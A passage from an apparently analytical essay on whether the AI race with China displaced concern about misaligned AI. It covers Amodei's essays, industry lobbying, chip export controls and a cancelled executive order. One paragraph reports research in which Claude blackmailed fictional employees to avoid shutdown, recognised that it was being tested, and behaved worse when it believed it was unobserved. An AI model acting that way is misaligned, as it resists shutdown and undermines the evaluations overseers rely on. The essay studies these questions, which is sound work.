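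His requests to the government were narrower than his fears. He summarised a plan that Anthropic had sent to the White House, with three proposals on security and three on economic opportunity:

- keep the export controls, which he called the most important policy for American national security in any field;
- have the government test models for national security risks, such as help with biological and nuclear weapons;
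- help AI companies defend themselves against industrial espionage, especially from China;
- speed up the approval of new medicines;
- build far more power supply, perhaps fifty gigawatts by 2027;
- measure the effects of AI on jobs and the economy.

None of these requests was specifically about AI escaping control. Amodei said that the government's AI Safety Institute probably had the wrong name, since its real work was measuring national security risks. He may have described it that way to protect the institute under the new administration. Misalignment was prominent in his remarks that evening but absent from the requests he described, as the limit hypothesis predicts. Testing models before release could still help catch a misaligned system.

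Esther Dyson, a writer and technology investor, asked Amodei whether people and their business models were a bigger danger than AI itself. He refused to rank the two and said people should not call one risk a distraction from another, because they would have to deal with all of them. This is the addition hypothesis stated as a rule, which is easier to follow in an hour-long interview than in a list of requests to the White House.

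### Two dangers in one essay

The fullest statement of both fears came in January 2026, in Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine being a national security adviser who learns that a country of fifty million geniuses will appear somewhere in about 2027. He lists five worries. The first is that the country might have hostile aims of its own, which he calls autonomy risk and which includes both misalignment and loss of control. The others are terrorists using its abilities, a state or company using it to seize power, mass unemployment, and the unpredictable effects of very fast change.

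Amodei first attacks "doomerism", by which he means the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He complains that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, often through sensational social media accounts. They sounded like preachers or science fiction writers and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He says this caused a backlash that made AI risk a partisan subject. By 2025 and 2026, he argues, politicians were basing many decisions on AI's opportunities, although real danger was much closer than in 2023.

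Amodei gives an insider's explanation of why talk of AI risk declined, and it doesn't involve China. In his account, the backlash discredited the subject and talk of opportunity replaced it. That counts against the replacement hypothesis, but Amodei has an interest in blaming people who wanted to stop his company's work, and he doesn't name any of them. He had also signed a public warning that AI could cause extinction during the period he complains about. Near the end of the essay, he offers a simpler explanation for the failure of safety measures: AI could earn trillions of dollars a year.

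On autonomy, Amodei rejects the view, which he attributes to Yann LeCun, that a system trained to follow instructions cannot turn on people. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks this treats a vague argument about incentives as a proof. In his experience, models absorb a range of humanlike personalities from their training text and are not single-minded, and later training selects among these personalities more than it gives the model a new goal.

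Amodei expects misaligned AI to fail in strange ways. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. It might take a moral idea to an extreme, such as exterminating people because they eat animals. He describes misalignment as "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but does not give the probability.

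His evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's research. When researchers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch, and models from other companies often did the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some safety tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internals so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse. Critics object that such experiments trap the model into misbehaving. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

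Before discussing terrorists and dictators, Amodei asks the reader to suppose that developers have solved the problem of AI autonomy. He then describes four tools of AI-powered autocracy: swarms of autonomous drones, surveillance that can read and interpret all communications, propaganda from an AI companion that has learned about its target for years, and superhuman strategic advice. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party has by far the clearest path to using them. He argues that nuclear weapons may not deter a conqueror, because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. He admits that this may prove impossible, but says "it seems too high stakes to take a risk".

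He also feared that recursive self-improvement would make the leader in AI hard to catch. In 2024 he had expected it to matter less than many people imagined, because other bottlenecks would limit its effects. Now he wrote that it had already begun at Anthropic, and that AI might be only a year or two from building its successor on its own. He argued that democracies had to reach that point before any authoritarian country did.

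Amodei takes both dangers seriously but responds to uncertainty about them in opposite ways. He wants to act now and sell China no chips, chip-making tools or data centres, because nobody knows whether the nuclear deterrent would hold. Nobody knows whether AI will go badly wrong on its own either, but there he wants governments to start with transparency laws, which require companies to disclose their safety practices, and to wait for stronger evidence before adding stronger rules. California and New York had passed transparency laws with Anthropic's support.

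Amodei defends being bolder about export controls than about safety regulation. He thinks export controls are simple and mostly work, whereas premature safety rules could force companies to run useless tests and discredit the whole safety effort. He is also willing for Anthropic to accept significant costs voluntarily. But he says he is cautious about regulation because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risk, and export controls do the same to chip makers. If he applied this caution evenly, he would have to be more hesitant about export controls or bolder about regulating against misaligned AI.

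### How a lead could buy time

Arguments for winning the AI race can also address fears of misalignment if the leading country uses its lead to be careful. Amodei made a version of this argument in April 2025 in *The urgency of interpretability* (Amodei, 2025). He worried that AI was advancing faster than interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and argued that researchers needed time to develop something like a medical scan for AI before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Among other measures, he proposed export controls to create a "security buffer" for this research. He did not think anyone could halt progress, and wrote in the opening, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it."

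He set out the full argument at the end of the January 2026 essay. He grants that taking time to build AI safely is "in genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian nations. He also rules out stopping AI or slowing it substantially. If every company in the democracies slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no way to enforce a promise from them. Instead he proposes what he calls a slight moderation:

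1. Democracies deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment, and so delay them by a few years at most. After that, he says in a note, they will build their own.
2. The delay gives democracies a buffer, which they can "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully.
3. A common legal framework, made up of industry standards and regulation, keeps the democracies' own companies from racing one another.
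4. The democracies still move fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.

The time available for caution is therefore the lead minus a comfortable margin. If the lead were two years and the margin eighteen months, democracies could spend six months on extra care. With a six-month lead, they might have no time for it. Amodei gives no figure for the margin. Recursive self-improvement makes it harder to estimate. Once that stage begins, a few months' lead could mean a very large difference in capability, but a leader who paused just before it might let a rival reach it first.

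The argument is coherent, and it gives someone who fears only misalignment a reason to support export controls. It resembles Aschenbrenner's 2024 proposal to use part of a lead for alignment work, but Amodei saw more clearly that the companies would have to stop competing. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google would take its place and the world would gain no time. The plan therefore needs the law as much as the chip ban. Amodei said American policymakers had largely rejected both.

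The plan also needs someone to decide when the coalition should stop extending its lead and start using it to slow down. The entente strategy calls for scaling quickly, and the January plan calls for more care. Both could be right at different times, but Amodei doesn't say what would trigger the switch. A government that had warned voters for years about a Chinese victory would find it hard to give up part of its lead on purpose, and the pressure not to would be greatest when AI was most dangerous.

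The plan closely fits the limit hypothesis. Amodei is sincere enough about misalignment to want extra time to address it, but he will accept only as much time as the race allows. In 2025 he named misaligned AI as a subject on which China might cooperate. In January 2026 he said he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, with a narrow exception for biological weapons.

### Good states and bad states

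Many of Amodei's critics object to the coalition itself. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called his view of international relations shockingly simplistic and summed it up as "We (the Good Democracies) must stop Them (the Bad Autocracies)". It also pointed out that Amodei was explaining the terrible power of AI while offering the technology to the American military, under a president who had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another.

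Amodei's January essay does discuss abuse by democracies, so the charge that he ignores it is unfair. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors most likely to use AI to seize power, democracies second, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. He compares democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can turn on the body. He notes that some democracies are already losing the safeguards that stop governments from using their armies and spies against their own citizens. AI makes this worse because a government that can run a drone army with very few people needs only those few to agree to its orders.

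Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda aimed at a country's own people entirely illegitimate, and says he would support new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment against AI-powered abuses. He is more flexible about fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions, because democracies may need them for defence, but he asks for great caution and proper safeguards.

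These limits answer only part of the criticism, because they mostly protect citizens from their own government, and the writer in Current Affairs objected to what the United States does to other countries. Amodei wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI and says certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons should perhaps count as crimes against humanity. But he does not explain what the coalition should do if its strongest member launches a war of aggression. The entente gives that member military superiority over everyone else and relies on its voters and courts to restrain it.

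### Both warnings from one speaker

Amodei discussed both the race and misalignment in the same texts for more than a year, which shows that a speaker can take up the race without dropping misalignment. *Machines of Loving Grace* barely mentions misalignment. *The Adolescence of Technology* devotes its first chapter, one of the longest, to it, and its warnings about China are as strong as before. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier essay was about benefits and the later one about risks. The AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found major problems with the later essay but judged it entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements.

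We can't infer from Amodei's consistency what other executives did. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, and the company has built its reputation on it, so Amodei would lose more than Altman if he stopped talking about it. Even if the replacement hypothesis is false of Amodei, it could be true of executives who had less reason to keep raising the subject.

In June 2026 Amodei asked for more. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clearly here and that transparency was no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously advanced AI could threaten computer security. He proposed mandatory testing by outside experts for four dangers, including loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block models that failed. He compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether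 aircraft are safe to fly. The proposal resembles the licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023 and later dropped.

Amodei returned to the coalition in his June essay and made the stakes sound higher than he had before. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described this as Cold War logic, with like-minded democracies separating themselves from autocracies. But Amodei also gave the coalition duties that he had not mentioned in 2024. Its members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and autonomy risks and would have to reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join if they met its standards, and he hoped that the whole world would eventually join.

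Amodei was willing to bind American companies, including his own, to the testing rules even if China did not adopt them, which is evidence against the limit hypothesis. A call to slow down would have been stronger evidence, because under the testing rules a company can go on training more capable models while the government decides whether to let it release the last one. He also wanted tighter export controls alongside the tests, which would help protect the American lead from any delay the tests caused.

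## How the race argument was used in Washington

Technology companies had been citing competition with China to Congress for years before Altman and Amodei did. Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018 against limits on facial recognition, when few politicians had heard of misaligned AI. If lobbyists were already citing China before anyone proposed AI safety laws, executives' use of the same argument in a later debate about safety is weaker evidence that they had dropped their fears of misaligned AI.

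The main history of the argument is *When the Chips are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh studies AI governance at Cambridge, and Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer. The four released the paper in April 2026, and the journal *Cambridge Forum on Technology and Global Affairs* has accepted it. One of them, a journalist, based much of an article in Transformer on the paper.

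The paper compares statements about China from 2017 to 2025 with what the speakers wanted from government at the time. It starts in 2017 because China's State Council published its national AI plan that year, and American technology and defence companies noticed. At first, companies cited China to avoid regulation and win military work. Under Biden, the argument was used to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, it was used to justify deregulation at home and, increasingly, selling American technology abroad. The paper finds that the story about China stayed much the same while the policies it supported changed and sometimes reversed.

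This kind of history can show who cited China, when, and in support of what. It leaves out the requests companies made without mentioning China, so it can't show how much of the lobbying used the argument.

The article also has ties to one side of the debate. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and until recently called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funds the centre where the journalist works, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The article discloses these links and names the foundation among the groups that shaped Biden's China policy, although readers might expect an article with such ties to treat people who worry about AI catastrophe leniently.

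### Facebook, antitrust and privacy

Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors working under different rules. An Associated Press photographer photographed his notes, which included a reply to proposals to break up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

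The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, quotes those notes in a 2023 essay introducing its timeline of the "AI arms race". The institute argues that the race with China grew from an occasional talking point into the settled position of a network of companies, officials and military bodies. By then, the argument was being used in policy on antitrust, data privacy and government support for industry.

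The antitrust campaign was the best organised. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a white paper that antitrust bills in the House threatened national security. It objected, for example, that one bill would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then sent a similar letter, and Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The following year, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce made the same argument against a federal privacy bill.

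The race argument did not always succeed. Biden declared in his 2021 order on competition that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition, at home and abroad. China was also acting against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, and adding data protection laws, which made it hard to claim that Chinese companies faced no such rules. AI Now does not think those laws are necessarily sufficient or well enforced.

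None of these disputes concerned AI that might escape control. Companies cited China against whichever rule Congress was considering, which in 2018 was privacy law. This counts against the replacement hypothesis, because companies regularly used the argument before Washington talked much about misalignment. But it makes the narrower complaint about policy more plausible, since companies used to making this argument against regulation could easily make it against AI safety laws.

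### The commission and the contracts

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission warned that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment.

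Schmidt had obvious ties to companies that would benefit. But the commission called the concentration of AI in a few companies a threat to American competitiveness, which was awkward for Google. AI Now says later proposals addressed this concern only superficially. For example, one plan to share computing power with researchers would probably have rented it from the same large companies.

The commission closed in October 2021. That month Schmidt and its former staff director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a privately funded body with the same stated goals. This let Schmidt keep making the case after his official mandate ended. By 2022 the project was recommending "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI.

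Defence companies wanted contracts. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, presented the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post to tell the president that America "Must Win the AI War".

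Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in these years, and Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The warnings may have helped, but the Pentagon was already interested. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had asked technology companies to work with the military because of China's ambitions. Karp and Wang were selling to people whose job is to think about enemies, so we can infer little from their emphasis on China about what they thought of misaligned AI.

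### People who feared AGI and wrote the chip controls

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer, citing an investigation by WIRED, traces the restrictions to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown University research centre and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at Schmidt's commission.

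These people had already heard of the dangers of advanced AI when they took up the issue of China. The controls had a military purpose too, but part of the case for them was that AGI might arrive soon and give whoever built it first a lasting advantage. The Cairo Review describes the resulting policy as part offensive, helping American companies pursue AGI, and part defensive, slowing China down. After ChatGPT's release, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage spread through the administration.

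Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worried about AI catastrophe, supported several of the institutions behind the race policy. It gave money to the Georgetown centre and to RAND, and it funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. This fits the addition hypothesis better than the replacement hypothesis, because some of the same people held both concerns and one concern helped produce the other.

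In private, though, China seems to have come first. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials had come back to China. Amadori and colleagues quote the passage's opening words, "Regardless of what was said in public". Biden had signed an order in 2023 requiring companies to share safety test results for their most powerful models with the government. The order was a real constraint, so the administration did not abandon safety, but its public statements understated how much China mattered to it.

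### Against safety laws

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the race argument against AI safety rules most boldly in a 2023 essay. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI" was that China would win global dominance and the West would not. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse writes that three points in Andreessen's five-point plan amount to a demand not to regulate AI. The extinction statement had named AI itself as the danger, and Andreessen's essay named China instead. Andreessen had never shared the signatories' fear, so he was disputing their warning rather than abandoning one of his own.

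His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, took the race argument to California in 2024. A state bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, which could have caught misaligned systems. The firm paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them, so the record does not show that the warning about China decided the matter.

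On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on safety test results. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said R1 proved that Trump was right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies" without asking whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised before taking office to undo Biden's AI rules, so Sacks was using the race to justify a decision that Trump had made before R1 came out.

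Other officials soon spoke the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a legal study from August 2025, uses examples to show how American policy came to treat AI as a matter of national survival, and how that view became a reason to remove rules. Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that authoritarian regimes were using AI to strengthen their military, intelligence and surveillance capabilities. In Congress, Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar security language in their submissions on the AI Action Plan, so it came from supporters of AI rules as well as opponents.

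Most of these statements do not mention misalignment. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, compared the two dangers most plainly in an order on military AI, quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He had weighed misalignment against losing the race and decided to accept the risk of misalignment, much as the limit hypothesis would predict of an executive. The same source quotes Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

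The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, using more AI in government and discouraging state AI laws. It also calls for federal research on interpretability and on controlling AI systems, but it asks companies to do very little on safety.

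Trade groups that year cited the race in arguing for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. One lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down in its race with China. The Senate struck the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, despite the warnings about China.

Much of the money then went to elections. In August 2025 OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns). It raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favoured AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta started two super PACs of its own and funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose Facebook and television advertisements warned of an AI race with China.

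Conservatives and administration officials also used the race argument against critics of AI in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the "existential threat" of AI with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the global standard, using "AI safety" to refer to the danger of foreign rules rather than uncontrolled AI. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes a related theory that Chinese propaganda was partly behind local opposition to data centres. Experts called the idea that China was meaningfully driving that opposition far-fetched.

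### Anthropic and Nvidia

Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, both say they want the United States to lead in AI, but they disagree completely about whether to sell chips to China. Huang adopted this language late. In 2025 he told CNN that he did not think it ultimately mattered who got there first, but by December 2026 he was telling lawmakers that the country could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China".

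Jensen Huang argues that a ban on chip sales to China protects Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He says they will improve faster, supply their home market and then sell abroad. If Chinese companies can buy American chips, he argues, they will go on depending on American technology. He accepts that national security requires some limits.

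Amodei replied in his January essay that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". He argued that Beijing would build its own chip industry whatever the United States did, and that sales would only help it until that industry was ready. Beijing's actions since then give his argument some support. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best, but Nvidia reported in August 2026 that Beijing had restricted some of the purchases. Beijing apparently wants to avoid depending on foreign chips. However, Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts privately admit the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips.

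The dispute is largely about what the two countries are racing towards. Someone who expects AGI within a few years, and expects the first country to get it to dominate, has a strong reason to deny China chips now. Many of Trump's advisers don't expect that. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", which consists of American chips, software and models. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a turn from guarding American chips to exporting them. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argued in May that heavy-handed attempts to slow China were likely to backfire, and that America would win by inventing faster and spreading its products.

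Sacks's position is coherent if the race is for customers, but it fits badly with the way he and others used the race against safety rules. A few months of testing could be a disaster if the first country to build AGI wins everything, but in a decades-long contest for market share the same delay would mean some lost sales. People who want to sell chips to China because no finish line is near need to explain how it can also be too near for safety testing. Amodei avoids this problem because his view that powerful AI is close supports the chip ban.

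Each company's view of the race matches its business interests. Nvidia wants access to a Chinese AI market that Huang put at $50 billion. Anthropic doesn't sell chips, and export controls hold back Chinese companies that compete with it. Both companies could still be right about parts of the question. Phenomenal World, which doesn't sell chips, also judged the Biden-era restrictions at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

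Lobbying can involve money as well as argument. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in December 2026 that the Trump administration had solicited a donation from Nvidia for the White House ballroom. He also said that approval of the H200 sales followed the company's $25 million gift within a couple of months (*US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, The Korea Times, 2026). That sequence doesn't prove a bargain, but a history based on speeches would miss this kind of influence.

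The controversy may also give chip controls new supporters. The Hindustan Times article reports that Chinese experts expect any American politicians who slow AI at home to impose a matching slowdown on Chinese companies, because opponents would otherwise accuse them of handing China victory. If the experts are right, politicians who want to regulate American AI could have to support chip controls too, and the race would limit safety policy but not prevent it.

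### The order Trump did not sign

On 21 May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an executive order on advanced AI a few hours before the ceremony. Ó hÉigeartaigh says the race with China served as the justification. Reporters covered the episode in detail, so it is a good case for judging how much influence the argument had.

The order was a response to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. In April, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing head of the Federal Reserve, had called bank executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to Associated Press' *Trump Calls off Signing New of Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The draft asked companies to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before release. Most reports gave a window of up to 90 days, while the New York Times reported 14 to 90 days,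 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Companies would take part voluntarily, and the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

Trump told reporters that day, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, Associated Press). He also said the order could have been a "blocker", a word other reports connect with investment, jobs and the wider economy. The lead over China was therefore one of at least two reasons he gave publicly.

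Accounts differ on what happened before he spoke. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had contacted Trump and persuaded him not to sign. Musk denied it and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Several reports agree that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, called on the Thursday morning. He had earlier indicated that he could accept the draft.

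Politico and other outlets reported that Sacks told Trump the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, a summary of the Post's story, gives more space to his other objections. He said that companies would feel forced to seek clearance even though the scheme was voluntary, that reviews could delay small updates to existing models, and that a later administration could turn the system against the industry. White House officials disputed these points, saying that the order covered only frontier models and would not bind a future president.

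Supporters of the order, like its opponents, claimed to be protecting the country from foreign rivals. Some officials cited China in arguing for a structured review. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* describes their general argument that hostile states could turn unvetted models against the United States.

The companies took different positions on the order. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, broadly supported it, though OpenAI had cited China in every request it made in 2025. Other companies wanted to cut the review to 14 days. An unnamed official dismissed the effort to Axios as something only the "doomers" wanted, which suggests that contempt for people who worry about AI catastrophe also played some part.

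Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker version in private. It asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with their frontier models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who called it "slightly weaker" than expected. Still, the administration had begun by scrapping Biden's order and was now asking to see models before the public did. The May objections, including the one about China, delayed the review and shortened its longest window by about two months, but did not stop it.

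The episode has more to do with misuse than misalignment. The draft was about hackers and security holes, and the reports don't mention any test for AI escaping control. Agencies with early access to a model could perhaps have tested for that too, and a shorter access period would have made it harder.

### Sincere fear and useful arguments

Many people who warn about China have good reasons to. AI Now, which thinks the companies use the race cynically, accepts that the Chinese government's surveillance is well documented. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress in 2026 that China was running several AI races at once and that its technological ambitions deserved a response. He favoured export controls, help for data centres and support for open-source models. Someone can take those ambitions seriously and still doubt, as Ó hÉigeartaigh does, that Beijing is rushing to build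 AGI.

Rendall and colleagues compare the AI lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a stake in competition, and that exaggerated foreign threats. This is a reason to check the companies' claims about China against other sources, but not to assume they are false, since an argument that profits a company can still be true.

Financial interest is poor evidence of motive, even in a case that looks suspicious. After Leopold Aschenbrenner published his 2024 essay on beating China to AGI, he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely believed the essay would have bought the same shares as someone who talked up the race to make money.

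Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the New America think tank, said it is "an open secret in DC" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. If she is right, people with all sorts of beliefs will mention China when they want something from Congress, so a warning about China in a lobbying document is weak evidence that its author fears China or has stopped fearing misaligned AI.

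Companies would probably also have opposed many of the same rules if they had not been able to cite China, though this is hard to know. Facebook had plenty of other reasons to give Congress for not breaking it up, and Sacks had several objections to the May order that didn't depend on China. The race may therefore have made the industry's opposition more persuasive without creating it.

The race argument may have had a larger effect on bills that were never introduced. Some legislators may have decided against proposing a safety bill because they expected opponents to accuse them of helping Beijing. Speeches and lobbying papers wouldn't record those decisions, but interviews with congressional staff might reveal how often they happened.

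## Word counts and surveys of listeners

Critics and defenders of the AI executives argue mostly from quotations, and both sides can find some that support them. A word count over a large body of text could show whether those quotations are typical. Researchers have counted race talk in the news, but a limited search found no study that counts both race talk and talk of misalignment in the same executives' texts over several years. Without such a study, the case for or against the replacement hypothesis depends on close reading of a few speakers.

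Surveys of the public help with a different question, which is whether people who want to beat China care less about safety.

### Race talk in the news, 2012 to 2020

The early counts came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown University centre where some of the people behind Biden's chip controls had worked. For its first study, CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles that Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs published between 2012 and 2019. The researchers looked for a "competition frame", meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more countries or companies.

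They also sorted the articles by purpose. Most writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or criticised the frame. A plain word count would have counted the critics together with the people they were criticising. The Americans most often associated with calls for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

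In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They counted a competition frame wherever AI was mentioned within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage". They also searched for three other frames: "killer robots", AI taking people's jobs, and AI creating great wealth. The "killer robots" frame covered articles that mentioned AI along with terms such as "autonomous weapons", "human control" or "existential risk".

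| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

In 2015 killer robots took up almost as large a share of AI articles as competition did, but by 2020 they were the rarest of the four frames. Competition doesn't appear to have displaced them, since its share also peaked in 2015, then fell and levelled off. The 96 killer-robot articles in 2020 were twice the yearly average for the previous eight years, but their share was small because news about AI had grown so much.

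The frames are also poor stand-ins for race framing and misalignment. "Killer robots" mainly refers to weapons that choose their own targets, and Imbrie and colleagues read the decline as a sign that worry about military AI had faded. The competition frame includes ordinary business rivalry. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of that frame's 1,702 occurrences, more than any other source.

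Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, covered more recent years with 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and about 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They used a statistical model that groups words with related meanings into topics, which can pick up themes that a fixed list of search terms would miss. They also interviewed AI professionals in 57 sessions. One of the three main debates they found was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. But newspapers and tweets can't show whether a particular chief executive stopped talking about misalignment.

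### One submission, word by word

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan. In those 15 pages, OpenAI (2025) used "PRC" (People's Republic of China) 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice, a total of 36. It did not use "loss of control", "misalignment" or "alignment".

"Safety" appears three times. One is in the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which OpenAI suggested turning into a single point of contact for companies. In the other two, OpenAI asked the government to represent American companies in bodies that set safety and security standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth safety and security policies".

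A careless search would give the wrong numbers even for a document as lopsided as this. Searching only for "China" would find three mentions and miss most of the other references to the country. Searching for words beginning with "align" would find four, plus a fifth in "CCP-aligned", but none of them concerns an AI system's goals. OpenAI wrote about countries aligned with democratic values or with Beijing, model training that aligns with the aims of copyright law, and workforces aligned with local industries.

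OpenAI's submission comes closest to describing an AI with hidden aims when it discusses Chinese models. OpenAI warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and wanted the US government to check foreign models for back doors. This is misuse, because a person would have given the models those aims, but a researcher who searched for "harm" might well count it as talk of dangerous AI.

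The count of zero for misalignment doesn't show a decline, because Altman's written testimony to the Senate in 2023 did not mention loss of control either. The count also reflects the purpose of the consultation. According to NITRD, the federal research office that helped run it, the government wanted to know which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Anthropic (2025) also opened its reply by supporting American "dominance and leadership".

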